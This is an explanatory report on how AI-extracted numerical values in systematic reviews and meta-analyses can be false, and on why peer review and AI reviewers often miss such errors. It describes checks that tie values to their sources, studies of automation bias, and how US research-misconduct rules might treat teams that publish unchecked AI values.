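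So the audits can't provide even a minimum or maximum for the rate of false values. They do show that authors and journals don't reliably catch plausible AI output before it reaches print, since they often miss an error that takes seconds to look up. The audits might also help to find papers whose numbers need checking. To test this, someone could check the values in papers with invented references, and in a matched set without them, against their sources and compare how many are false. Nobody seems to have done this yet.

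## Whether peer review catches false values or adds its own

A peer reviewer receives the manuscript and perhaps some supplementary files, but usually not the papers the authors copied their numbers from. The reviewer can therefore judge whether a value is plausible and agrees with the rest of the manuscript, but has to find the original paper to check whether the value was copied correctly.

### What reviewers check

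Guidance for reviewers tends to focus on a study's methods. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, for example, tells reviewers to check whether the researchers randomly assigned people to groups and concealed the assignment, whether the groups were similar at the start, and whether follow-up was adequate. A reviewer can check all of this from the manuscript.

Tracing copied numbers is a separate and much slower job. A meta-analysis of 20 trials that takes an average, a standard deviation and a number of participants for two groups in each trial uses 120 copied values. If a reviewer needed two minutes to find and compare each one, checking them all would take four hours, plus the time to obtain the 20 papers.

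Reviewers who do open the source find many problems. Staff at the Immune Epitope Database, which collects published results on what the immune system recognises, copy data from papers, and a colleague reviews each record. *A behind‐the‐scenes tour of the IEDB curation process* reports that these reviewers found issues in 72 of 97 papers analysed. Of the 192 issues, 102 were curation errors and 74 were data the first person had missed.

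Ordinary peer review also misses errors in the trial papers themselves. *Errata for trial publications are not uncommon, are frequently not trivial* found that journals had later corrected 24 of 127 articles included in systematic reviews. The errors included standard errors reported as standard deviations. Production may have introduced some of the errors after the reviewers had finished.

### How many errors reviewers find

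Researchers can measure reviewers' performance by planting errors in a manuscript and counting how many the reviewers report. *Keep calm and carry on* describes a study in which researchers added nine major and five minor errors to each of three papers and sent them to over 600 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper. On average, they found 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, or about 30%. *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing* reports that in several studies of this kind, no reviewer found every error and some found none.

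Using more than one reviewer helps journals catch errors. If each reviewer has a 30% chance of spotting an error and they work independently, three reviewers have a 66% chance of catching it (1 − 0.7³), and five have an 83% chance. Real panels would do worse, since some errors are hard for everyone to spot. The guide to reviewing trials cites the *BMJ* study as evidence about flaws in how trials are conducted and reported, which a careful reader can often see in the manuscript. But a wrongly copied value may leave no sign there. If only one reviewer in 50 would check it against the source, five reviewers have a 10% chance of catching it.

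The invented references at NeurIPS 2025 show that several expert readers can miss errors that are easy to check. Ansari notes that each of the 53 affected papers had three to five reviewers. One reference listed its authors as John Smith and Jane Doe, which should have looked odd to anyone who read it. According to Goldman's *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (2026), the NeurIPS board said it had instructed reviewers to flag hallucinations. But the reviewers had a great deal to read, with 21,575 submissions to the main track, up from 12,343 two years earlier.

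This case can't show how often reviewers catch invented references, because the list covers only accepted papers. Reviewers may have caught others in papers that the conference rejected or the authors corrected. Authors may also have added some references after review, while preparing the final version. Late additions can't explain the ICLR 2026 cases, where GPTZero found over 50 invented references in papers still under review. Reviewers had rated some of those papers 8 out of 10.

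The NeurIPS board also pointed out that a wrong reference doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper's content. However, a wrong value in a meta-analysis directly affects the result.

### How many reviews AI writes

Reviewers now use AI too, so a review can also contain false readings. The best-known figures on AI-generated reviews come from ICLR 2026, which made its reviews public. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) uses labels from the detector EditLens, which classified 15,899 of the 75,800 reviews (21%) as AI-generated.

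Estimates of AI use in peer review may be too high or too low. Duarte, Tufts and colleagues (2026), in *Sem-Detect*, point out that EditLens estimates how heavily AI has edited a text, so it may give similar scores to a review that AI wrote from scratch and one that a person wrote and AI polished. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) found a growing AI presence in reviews for ICLR and *Nature Communications*, and notes that its percentages probably understate how many reviewers had some help from AI. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, cite a *Nature* news report that more than half of researchers now use AI for peer review, often against guidance.

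Some conferences use AI openly in peer review. Biswas and colleagues ran a pilot for AAAI-26, another large AI conference, in which all 22,977 papers in the main track's full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI reviews included no score or recommendation.

### What AI reviews get wrong

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful study of such reviews. In it, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Some criticisms came from the papers' original reviewers and the rest from three AI models, which had access to the text, figures, supplements and code. A criticism counted as correct if the problem existed in the paper and the reviewer had stated it clearly.

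| Reviewer | Criticisms rated correct | Incorrect or unclear criticisms per review |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | about 0.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | about 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | about 0.7 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | about 0.7 |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | about 1.1 |

The right-hand column follows from the study's counts of criticisms and its 109 sets of ratings. By that measure the AI reviews were no worse than the best human ones, but only because the researchers limited each review to five criticisms. A longer AI review would probably contain more false ones. The ratings are also imprecise, because two scientists rating the same criticism disagreed about its correctness 14% of the time, about as often as scientists rated an AI criticism incorrect.

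In 37 comments, the scientists pointed out that an AI reviewer had called something missing when the paper contained it. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, criticised a study of air pollution for ignoring a known bias in climate models, although the manuscript described a correction for it and gave the equation. Six comments concerned a misread figure or caption, five an inaccurate or invented quotation, and one a misread table. Because commenting was optional, these counts aren't error rates, but they fit the pattern in data extraction, where models have more often overlooked information than misread it.

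AI reviewers can also invent observations about figures they haven't seen. The tests in *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) gave models only the text of each paper, yet some of the reviews criticised the figures. One said that Figure 8 lacked clear axis labels, which the model couldn't have known. Such comments were rare, but an author or editor would have no reason to suspect that the reviewer hadn't seen the figure.

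In the AAAI-26 pilot, authors and reviewers reported that the AI reviews misread some equations and tables. On a scale from −2 to 2, survey respondents rated the AI reviews 0.22 points worse than human reviews for making technical errors, but 0.67 points better for identifying technical errors in the papers. The survey was voluntary, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

Human reviewers make false claims too. For *HalluPeer* (2026), researchers ran a detector on 13,803 reviews from NeurIPS 2024, which they treat as human-written, and inspected 200 of the flagged passages by hand. Some contained real errors of the same kinds that AI reviewers make, though some of these reviewers may have used AI. Others repeated exaggerated or unsupported claims from the paper under review. A review could likewise repeat a false value when summarising a paper's results, and an editor may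 take this as a sign that the reviewer checked it.

False praise may be harder to correct than false criticism. Authors will object if a review denies their paper credit for a correction it made, but they have little reason to object to credit for a result it doesn't contain. Kim, Yoon and colleagues rated only criticisms, so their figures don't cover false praise.

It isn't clear how often these mistakes affect decisions. At AAAI-26, 13.8% of the reviewers and chairs who answered said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, a figure that includes changes for the better. ICLR asked authors to report reviews with many false claims or invented references. It used AI detectors only to decide which reviews to examine, and had senior committee members identify the bad ones.

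### AI as an error finder

AI reviewers also find many real errors, including some that people miss. Kim, Yoon and colleagues counted a criticism as fully useful if it was correct, significant and well supported. GPT-5.2 met that standard in 60.0% of its criticisms, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewers. About a quarter of the AI criticisms were ones no human reviewer had made, and 82% of those were correct. The scientists praised the AI reviewers for tedious work such as reading the submitted code and comparing numbers across sections. One admitted that they don't regularly check code because it takes so long.

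Models have improved quickly at finding planted errors. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) describes an early test in which models found the error in 7 of 13 computer science papers. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), researchers planted ten errors in each of ten papers, and current models found them so easily that the test was useless. The researchers had to make the errors subtler, partly by deleting information that a reader would need. They didn't measure false alarms.

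How developers set up a model still affects how many errors it finds. Biswas and colleagues planted 783 errors of various kinds in published papers. A model with a single prompt found 43% of them, while the full AAAI-26 system, which reviews a paper in several stages and can run code, found 64%. Both figures are above the 30% for *BMJ* reviewers, but the errors and papers were different, so this isn't a fair comparison between AI and people.

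None of these results shows how well AI reviewers check copied values. The closest test is in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), for which Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints and ran up to twelve AI reviewers on them. Their "citation" errors misrepresent a cited work. A subtle one might shift a quoted value by the size of its uncertainty, while a blatant one reverses the cited conclusion. Their "numerical" errors are contradictions within the manuscript, such as percentages that add up to more than 100. The table gives average detection rates, excluding two small models that found almost nothing.

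| Planted errors | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation, astrophysics | 8.7% | 13.1% | 24.3% |
| Citation, machine learning | 21.5% | 31.1% | 51.9% |
| Numerical, astrophysics | 53.6% | 58.7% | 72.0% |
| Numerical, machine learning | 57.0% | 69.6% | 71.1% |

In both fields, the AI reviewers found even blatant citation errors less often than subtle numerical ones. A model can find a contradiction within a manuscript by reading it carefully, but it may need the cited paper to find a misquotation. Most of the systems couldn't access cited papers. Claude Code could download them but never did in the astrophysics test.

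Skepthical, the researchers' own system, always downloads cited papers. It found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system in the main comparison found more than 26.7%. It had no such advantage in machine learning, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, given detailed instructions, each found 57.8% without opening any sources, and Skepthical found 53.3%. Zubeldia and colleagues think the models were already very familiar with the machine learning literature. Familiarity may help a model detect that a famous method has been credited to the wrong paper, but it is unlikely to help it check a standard deviation that appears in one table of one trial.

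Even Skepthical missed half of the citation errors, mostly because it never selected the affected claim for checking. It checks up to ten statements per paper, then up to three more that look suspicious. In a meta-analysis with 120 copied values, 13 checks of one value each would cover 11% of them.

### False alarms

An AI reviewer that flags everything would find every error, so detection rates mean little unless false flags are also counted. Zubeldia and colleagues ran the same systems on unaltered copies of the papers and calculated what share of the flags were clearly false. Apart from the two small models, every system in the main comparison had a share below 9% in astrophysics. In machine learning, the highest share was 22.7%. Flags about mathematics were the least reliable, with 30% false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

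The wording of the prompt affects both the share of errors found and the share of flags that are false. In astrophysics, GPT-5.5 given long instructions found 61.3% of all planted errors, and 3.4% of its flags were false. Given a short prompt that only named the kinds of error to look for, it found 68.9%, but 17.1% of its flags were false.

Skepthical had low false-alarm rates of 2.8% and 4.0%, but the researchers used its own mathematics module to judge every system's mathematical flags, which may have favoured it. AI models also did most of the other judging, and a person checked the detection results for only one paper. Newer models have come out since, so current systems may do better.

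Another approach is to look for numbers that differ sharply from those in similar papers. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-based Scientific Literature Analysis Using Peer Context Outlier Detection* (2026) tested this on 168 synthetic papers, a quarter of which contained values three to five times outside the normal range. The method flagged 53 papers, including all 42 with corrupted values and 11 without. It might well detect a standard error entered as a standard deviation, but it would miss small misreadings and could flag a correct value from an unusual trial.

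Biswas et al. and Zubeldia et al. planted errors in papers by editing the source text, which can change a sentence, an equation or a table but not usually the image of a plot. Their detection rates therefore don't show whether an AI reviewer would notice that a bar in a figure disagrees with the number in the text.

AI tools with access to the original papers have helped find wrong values in published reviews, as Elicit did for Lagisz and colleagues. Finding these errors required rereading the sources, which peer reviewers seldom do.

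### When an AI reviewer is an independent check

Suppose an author's AI tool has entered a standard error as a standard deviation, and the journal uses an AI reviewer that is given only the manuscript. The reviewer may flag an effect size of 2.0 when the other four are 0.2, but it can't confirm the mistake, and it would probably miss a smaller one. Using a different model wouldn't solve this, because the evidence needed to confirm the mistake isn't in the manuscript.

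If the AI reviewer does open the source, it may still repeat the mistake of the author's tool, because models' errors are correlated. Kim, Yoon and colleagues compared pairs of criticisms that different reviewers made of the same paper. The two criticisms were essentially the same in 20.9% of pairs from AI reviewers and 3.4% of pairs from human reviewers, even though the AI models came from three companies. This is indirect evidence, since it measures how often reviewers raise the same problems and not how often they make the same mistakes, but it suggests that a second AI reviewer adds less than a second human reviewer.

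Using a different method may help more than using a different model. Zubeldia and colleagues calculated how closely the errors found by different systems matched. For citation and numerical errors, the correlation between Skepthical and Claude Code was only about 0.04, even though both relied at least partly on Claude Opus 4.7. Skepthical had read the cited papers, while Claude Code had written programs to check calculations. The exact figure is uncertain because there were only about 45 errors of each type.

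A reviewing model that sees the author's number before reading the source may be more inclined to find that number than one asked only to report what the table contains. Skepthical uses a blind reading for numbers within the manuscript. Two models extract a number from a passage, and a third reads the passage without seeing their answer and reports what it finds. Skepthical runs a check only if all three agree. The same procedure could be used to compare an extraction sheet with the original trials, though it wouldn't catch errors that all three models share.

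Peer review can also lose its independence before submission. Several AI reviewers are open to the public, and authors can use them to find and fix problems in a draft, which should improve the paper. But if the journal then runs the same system, the errors that remain will mostly be ones it has already missed, and a clean report will be much weaker evidence than it looks.

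## Checks that tie a value to its source

Because peer reviewers rarely open the original papers, a review team has to catch most false values itself. Several checks can help, but each catches only some kinds of error. The table is a rough guide and assumes the team does every check properly.

| Check | Invented value | Misread value | Omitted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation or page reference | Usually caught | Caught if someone reads the passage in context | Missed |
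| Saved calibration points from a plot | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Arithmetic with other reported numbers | Sometimes caught | Sometimes caught | Missed |
| Independent second extraction | Usually caught | Caught unless both extractors err alike | Caught unless both miss it |
| Repeated runs of one model | Caught if the answers vary | Caught if the answers vary | Caught if the answers vary |

### Quotations and page references

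Provenance is a record of where in a source a value came from, such as a page number, a table cell or a verbatim quotation. *GUEST* (2026), a set of preliminary guidelines for using AI in reviews, tells researchers to make the tool give a quotation or page reference for each value. It takes extraction errors seriously because they are hard to detect later in a review.

This requirement works best against invented values. A tool that enters 5.1 for a standard deviation the paper doesn't report has to leave the quotation blank, quote something irrelevant or make up a quotation. A program can detect a made-up quotation almost instantly by searching the paper for it.

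*Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (2026) describes SCILIRE, a system that compares every extracted cell with the source document and displays how closely they match. It uses fuzzy matching, which tolerates small differences. This suits text, but one wrong digit in a long entry hardly changes the score, so numbers need an exact match as well. The provenance of a calculated value, such as the example trial's standard deviation of 5.09, is the formula and its inputs.

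A tool can quote a paper accurately and still misread the number. For example, it might quote a table row containing "32.1 (1.02)" but mistake the standard error for a standard deviation. A program that checks the quotation would pass the entry because the row exists and contains 1.02. The footnote that identifies the statistic is outside the quotation. *What level of automation is “good enough”?* reports that a tool gave 32 as the size of a control group with 17 members. If 32 appeared anywhere in that paper, the tool could have quoted it accurately. Somebody has to read enough of the page to see which group, time point and statistic a number belongs to.

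*The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a survey of research on security flaws, used AI-drafted records that included a quoted passage to support each value. A check of 372 values still found 19 wrong (5.1%), all in the same field. Errors confined to one field are easier to fix because someone who spots the pattern can recheck that column instead of the whole sheet.

Quoted passages also need to be short. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) reports a test in which eight people used passages from a tool called BLIP to judge AI answers. They rated the passages 4.75 out of 5 but found long ones hard to interpret even when they contained nothing unnecessary, though highlighting the relevant sentences helped.

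### Plots and arithmetic

A value read from a plot can't be backed by a quoted sentence, but digitising programs such as WebPlotDigitizer can save the calibration points and the position of each mark, so that anyone can open the file and check them. Suppose an axis runs from 0 to 50 over 400 pixels, and someone types 40 for the top tick. A mark 240 pixels up will be read as 24 instead of 30, and every other value from that axis will also be 20% too low. The mistake is obvious in the saved file, even if the numbers look reasonable in the extraction sheet.

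Remeasuring finds errors, as it did when reviewers checked the questions for PlotGround. An agent that measures a bar's height in pixels can save its code and coordinates for others to inspect, but a model that estimates the height by eye leaves no such record.

Arithmetic checks work because the numbers in a paper constrain one another. Suppose the sheet lists a standard deviation of 1.02 for the 25 treated people in the example trial, and their confidence interval is 4.2 points wide. A standard deviation of 1.02 would imply a standard error of 0.20 and an interval only 0.8 points wide. A standard error of 1.02 gives an interval of 4.2 points, so the number is evidently in the wrong column.

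The GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means), which Nick Brown and James Heathers devised for psychology papers, checks whether an average is possible for a given number of people. If everyone's score is a whole number, the total must be too, so the average for 25 people must be a multiple of 1/25, or 0.04.

Suppose a tool reports that the paper gives the treated group's average as 32.14. The group's 25 scores are whole numbers, so their total must be too, but 25 times 32.14 is 803.5. The nearest possible totals, 803 and 804, give averages of 32.12 and 32.16, so somebody should reopen the paper. The tool may have estimated the value from a figure, or the trial's authors may have made a mistake that the tool copied correctly.

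The test is weaker for larger groups. With two decimal places, a wrong average with random final digits would pass 25% of the time for 25 people, 80% for 80, and always for 100 or more. If the paper gives only one decimal place, the test works only for groups of fewer than ten. The test can also flag a correct average when scores aren't whole numbers, or when people dropped out and the average covers fewer participants than the sheet lists.

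Percentages allow a similar check. *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* reports that 48 data points (15.5%) were missing from its source studies. Its two raters each assessed 242 data points, or 484 together, but 48 is 19.8% of 242 and 9.9% of 484. A tool's output of "48 (15.5%)" would match the paper, but a reviewer should find out what the 15.5% is a percentage of before using it.

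A spreadsheet can run these checks on a thousand values in seconds, but they catch an invented value only if it conflicts with another number. If a tool makes up a standard deviation and then calculates the standard error from it, the two will agree.

### Omitted values and second extraction

*The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* points out that no quotation can prove that a value is absent. An extraction form can still record why a cell is blank. The survey uses one code when a question doesn't apply to a paper and another when it applies but the paper doesn't answer it. An extraction form could add a code for a page or figure that the tool couldn't read. But a model can choose "not reported" wrongly, so someone has to search again for the missing values that matter.

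A second extraction is the most direct way to find omissions. If one extractor enters 5.1 and the other enters "not reported", someone has to go back to the paper. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* used Covidence for its human data, a review management program that flags such conflicts automatically.

Double extraction by people is slow. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping* reports that people took about 32 hours to double-extract one set of papers, whereas AI took about three and a half hours and cost $4.50. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* therefore proposes that AI replace the second extractor, leaving the second person to compare the two versions and settle the differences.

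This arrangement works best when the person and the tool make different mistakes. In *Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance*, a test of the ISLaR platform, 61.0% of the platform's extraction errors were on items where human reviewers had also disagreed. If that is typical, a single person is least reliable on the items where the tool's output most needs checking.

Using two models costs very little. In the knee surgery test by Vivekanantha and colleagues, the two models took 27 and 36 minutes and cost $3.22 in total. Both were fully correct in 315 of the 384 fields. They gave the same correct or partly correct answer in 342, so they apparently agreed on an incomplete answer in the other 27. A team that checked only disagreements would have missed those 27, along with any matching answers among the 15 fields that both models got wrong.

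Agreement between models may be more useful for simple tasks. Courvoisier et al., in *Beyond human gold standards*, accepted answers when several small open models agreed and sent uncertain cases to people. Their method was over 95% accurate at extracting sample sizes from abstracts. Abstracts contain far fewer numbers that a model could confuse than full papers do.

Changing the instructions can also help to find omissions. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), researchers gave Claude two sets of instructions for the same ten sources. Together, the two found 24 of the passages a human reviewer had extracted, but only one passage appeared in both sets of results. The passages were mostly text, not numbers, but the result suggests that a single prompt can miss a lot.

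### Repeated runs measure consistency

Running the same model several times shows how stable its answers are. *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline* measured this by extracting each field ten times and taking the share of runs that gave the most common answer. If eight of the ten runs return 5.1, the agreement rate is 80%, even if the source paper reports a different value.

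A model can be consistently wrong, so agreement between repeated runs is weak evidence that a value is right. Disagreement is still a good reason to check the paper. In preliminary tests for *What level of automation is “good enough”?*, repeated runs gave almost identical content because the researchers had set the models' randomness to zero, but the same models missed more than half of the statistical results with the general prompt.

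### When people approve without looking

Most of these checks end with a person comparing a value with its source. That person may be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion and disregard evidence against it.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, tested this with 162 members of the public, who judged AI-extracted answers about three articles on threatened animals. The researchers deliberately made 30% of the answers wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an explanation written by an AI model. The right-hand column of the table is calculated from the other percentages.

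| What people could see | Time per answer | Judgements that were correct | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 19% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 60% |

People who saw the explanations accepted more than half of the wrong answers and were just as confident as the other participants. Their overall accuracy was only slightly lower because they also accepted nearly all the right answers. The paragraphs were the best compromise for simple facts, while the full article seemed to work better for lists and summaries.

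The test conditions were unfavorable to explanations because the researchers had told the model to justify every answer, right or wrong, and this group couldn't open the article. Professional reviewers might also be more careful. Even so, a review tool that displays a persuasive explanation beside each value could make checking faster but less accurate.

Wrong suggestions can mislead experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Accuracy fell from 79.7% with correct suggestions to 19.8% with wrong ones among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

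The effect is sometimes smaller. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, wrong AI feedback lowered participants' accuracy by only 4.8 percentage points, or 9.6 points among students, and correct feedback raised it by 13.4 points. Participants gave their own answer before seeing any feedback, which may have protected them.

There is also evidence, beyond the large comparison by Gartlehner and colleagues, that human verification of AI output works well. *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* found that human-verified AI extraction from patient records was faster and more accurate than fully manual work. In the pilot in *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, two researchers were 85% accurate with AI help and 80% without it, and took 83 seconds per item instead of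 114. *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* reports about 13 minutes of human review per paper, compared with 36 minutes for extraction by hand.

AI may save less time on some tasks. In a small randomised trial, *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, extraction took 27.5 minutes with AI and 34.5 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Every extracted item was correct in both conditions, so the trial couldn't show whether people would have caught an error.

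Higher accuracy doesn't prove that verification caught any errors. Suppose a tool is right 95% of the time and a person working alone is right 90% of the time. Someone who approves all the tool's values unread will be 95% accurate and appear to have improved on manual work. A team can test whether its checkers are checking the values by planting some wrong ones in the sheet, as Irons and colleagues did, and counting how many the checkers find.

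Another safeguard is to have people extract the data before they see any AI output. The two reviewers for *Acceptance and Commitment Therapy for Children, Adolescents, and Young Adults With Cancer* did this and then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a cross-check. *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026) followed the same order with GPT-4, and a person settled every disagreement. This saves no human extraction time, but it prevents the model's output from biasing the initial human reading.

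### Matching the check to the risk

Few teams can check everything with equal care. In *What level of automation is "good enough"?*, Lingbo Li, Anuradha Mathrani and Teo Susnjak divide extracted data into three tiers by how hard they are to extract and how much harm an error would do. The table shows their targets alongside the highest average recall in their own tests and the corresponding precision.

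| Tier and type of data | Target recall / precision | Best recall / its precision | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Study information, such as location and population | 80% / 90% | 84% / 89% | Optional review; accept automatically unless the model's confidence is low |
| 2. Quality assessment, such as risk of bias | 85% / 95% | 78% / 95% | Interpret vague or implicit reporting |
| 3. Statistical results, such as averages and effect sizes | 90% / 95% | 76% / 95% | Verify the direction of the effect, completeness and comparison groups |

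The proposal directs human effort to the values that determine the pooled estimate and requires a link to the source text for each one. But on average, no combination of model and prompt the researchers tested reached both targets in any tier, including the tier they describe as achievable now. The models came out between July 2024 and April 2025. Newer ones may well reach the targets, but a team should test this before accepting values automatically. It also shouldn't rely on a model's stated confidence until it has compared that confidence with actual errors.

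A value's tier should depend on how the review uses it as well as on its type. Average age is background information in most reviews. But if the question is whether a drug works better in older people, age goes directly into the analysis, and a wrong value can change the answer.

### Where to spend a hundred checks

Suppose a review records 50 values for each of 20 trials, or 1,000 in total, and 30 of them (3%) are wrong. The main result uses 120 of the 1,000 values, as in the earlier example of a 20-trial meta-analysis. If errors are spread evenly, 3.6 of those 120 are wrong on average. The next table assumes that each check takes two minutes and that the checker catches every error.

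| Plan | Values checked | Time | Errors found | Errors left in the main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10% | 100 | 3.3 hours | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Random 25% | 250 | 8.3 hours | 7.5 | 2.7 |
| Every value behind the main result | 120 | 4.0 hours | 3.6 | 0 |
| Every value behind the main result and 10% of the rest | 208 | 6.9 hours | 6.2 | 0 |

Checking a random 10% of values raises the chance that all 120 values behind the main result are right only from about 2.6% to 3.7%. Checking those 120 instead takes only 40 minutes longer and, if the checker is perfect, removes every error among them. A checker who accepted 26% of wrong values, as the full-article group did in the study by Irons and colleagues, would leave about one error.

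Random checks give a rough estimate of the error rate. Three errors in 100 values, for example, are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.6% to 8.5%. Random checks can also reveal a fault that recurs throughout a column. In *AI-driven evidence synthesis*, a test of Claude on randomised trials, 79 of the 98 wrong values concerned participant numbers. A team that noticed this in a sample could have found about four fifths of the errors by rechecking only those items.

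*A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) teaches that checking a 25% stratified sample, drawn from every category of data, is enough for most research when the tool works directly from papers. That may be enough to decide whether to trust a column, but in this example it would leave about 22 of the 30 errors in the sheet unless the team followed up any patterns it found.

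The 120 cells should include any that the tool marked "not reported". A missing standard deviation can remove a trial from the analysis, and someone who checks only the filled cells won't notice if the paper did report one.

### What review tools offer

Review tools increasingly make it easier to trace values to their source. Elicit says that users can go from each extraction to the supporting quotation, table or figure in one click. This should make checking considerably faster, provided that users click through and read the text around the highlighted passage.

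The company's accuracy figures are the vendor's own claims. It says its tool's hallucination rate matched that of experienced reviewers across 5,100 data points, and an Elicit page on an earlier evaluation reports 1,502 correct extractions and nine incorrect, or 99.4% accuracy. That count lists no omissions, and accuracy was much lower when Lagisz and colleagues tested Elicit on their own reviews.

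Elicit also says that PRISMA 2020 "requires verifying every extracted value". But PRISMA is a reporting guideline, so authors can comply by describing how they collected and confirmed their data, even if they state that they checked only some of the values. *PRISMA-LLM* (2026), a proposed supplement for reviews that use AI, would make such statements more informative by asking authors to report how many items AI, people or both processed, and to share their prompts, validation samples and audit logs where they can.

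A tool's average accuracy, as reported by a vendor or a published test, can also be much higher than its accuracy on a field that a particular review depends on. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping*, AI extraction was 92.0% accurate on average and made no mistakes on participants' heights and weights, but it was 57.6% accurate on the time between a person's COVID-19 infection and their participation in the study.

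## Who answers for a false value, and what the rules require

If a review team skips these checks and publishes a meta-analysis with a standard deviation that an AI tool invented, the journal can correct or retract the paper whatever caused the error. Punishing the team is harder to justify, because a wrong number doesn't show whether they made an honest mistake, were careless or committed misconduct.

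### What counts as misconduct

In the United States, biomedical researchers with federal funding, for example from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), must follow the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) regulation *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024). It limits misconduct to fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, and excludes honest error. Fabrication means making up data or results and recording or reporting them. Falsification includes changing or omitting data so that the record no longer represents the research accurately.

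A finding of misconduct requires more than a false value. According to the law firm Duane Morris, the conduct must also be a significant departure from accepted practice in the field, and the researcher must have acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The evidence must show that this is more likely than not.

The previous version of the regulation, from 2005, left those three adverbs undefined. *Intentionally* now means with the aim of carrying out the act, and *knowingly* means with awareness of it. The legal briefing *Long-Awaited Changes to Research Misconduct Rules Have Arrived* also quotes the new definition of *recklessly* as doing or reporting research "with indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism". An author who was only careless may have the paper retracted and face discipline at work, but hasn't committed misconduct under the federal rule.

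An author can't escape a misconduct finding just by claiming an honest error. In its *Guidance on Honest Error* (2025), the Office of Research Integrity (ORI), which oversees these cases, advises universities to review the research record, look for similar problems in the person's other work and consider whether the mistake is scientifically plausible. Reasonable steps to make sure the data were accurate count in the author's favour. When there are many allegations, ORI suggests checking whether most of the errors changed the data to fit the hypothesis.

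That last check could mislead a committee if an AI tool made the errors. A tool that keeps entering standard errors as standard deviations exaggerates every effect. Because most authors hope for an effect, an innocent team's data would look doctored. The saved prompts and outputs might clear the team, but Ankura's *The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI’s New AI Guidance* points out that such records may be scattered across personal devices, browser sessions and temporary chat histories, and that universities may struggle to recover them.

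### Is it reckless to report an unchecked AI value?

The argument that accepting an AI tool's values without checking any is reckless has four steps. Researchers who use AI in late 2026 have almost all heard that it makes things up, so the risk is known. Checking a value takes a few minutes, so someone who never checks any is indifferent to that risk. Because the extracted values are the data of a meta-analysis, an invented value is made-up data. And Cochrane requires two people to extract outcome data, so accepting a tool's values unchecked is a large departure from accepted practice. NIH and ORI staff similarly warned in May that researchers who use AI recklessly and deviate from accepted practices "may cross the line into research misconduct" (NIH, 2026).

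The best reply is that the definition requires indifference to a risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, rather than to a risk of error. Most of the mistakes AI tools make in data extraction are omissions and misreadings. People make mistakes in about 15% of extracted items, and nobody accuses them of misconduct for it. A team that chose its tool because published tests found it at least as accurate as human reviewers has considered the risk and may have reduced it. Also, if most teams in a field come to rely on AI extraction with light checking, a team that does the same no longer departs from accepted practice.

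The history of the definition seems to support this reply, since HHS had proposed the words "without proper caution despite a known risk" and the final version doesn't mention caution. But Foley & Lardner's *Research Misconduct* quotes ORI's explanation that the new wording makes the definition specific to research and to the three kinds of misconduct, which is different from deciding to excuse incautious researchers.

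The reply works better for misread values than for invented ones. When a tool fills an empty cell with 5.1, it has invented a value. A team that knows its tool does this and copies the cells anyway is ignoring a risk of made-up data. Saying that the tool made up the number wouldn't help the team much. The National Science Foundation's definition of misconduct explicitly includes acts committed through AI-based tools, according to Ohio State's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Research Guidelines*.

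The table applies the federal definitions to five teams that each published an invented value. Committees could reasonably disagree about the second and third rows.

| What the team did | Likely classification |
|---|---|
| Checked every value behind the main result and missed one | Honest error |
| Checked a sample, found no faults and described this in the paper | Honest error, or carelessness if the sample was too small |
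| Checked nothing, and said so in the paper | Carelessness or recklessness, depending on what the team knew about the tool |
| Saw the tool invent values in a pilot, then checked nothing | Recklessness |
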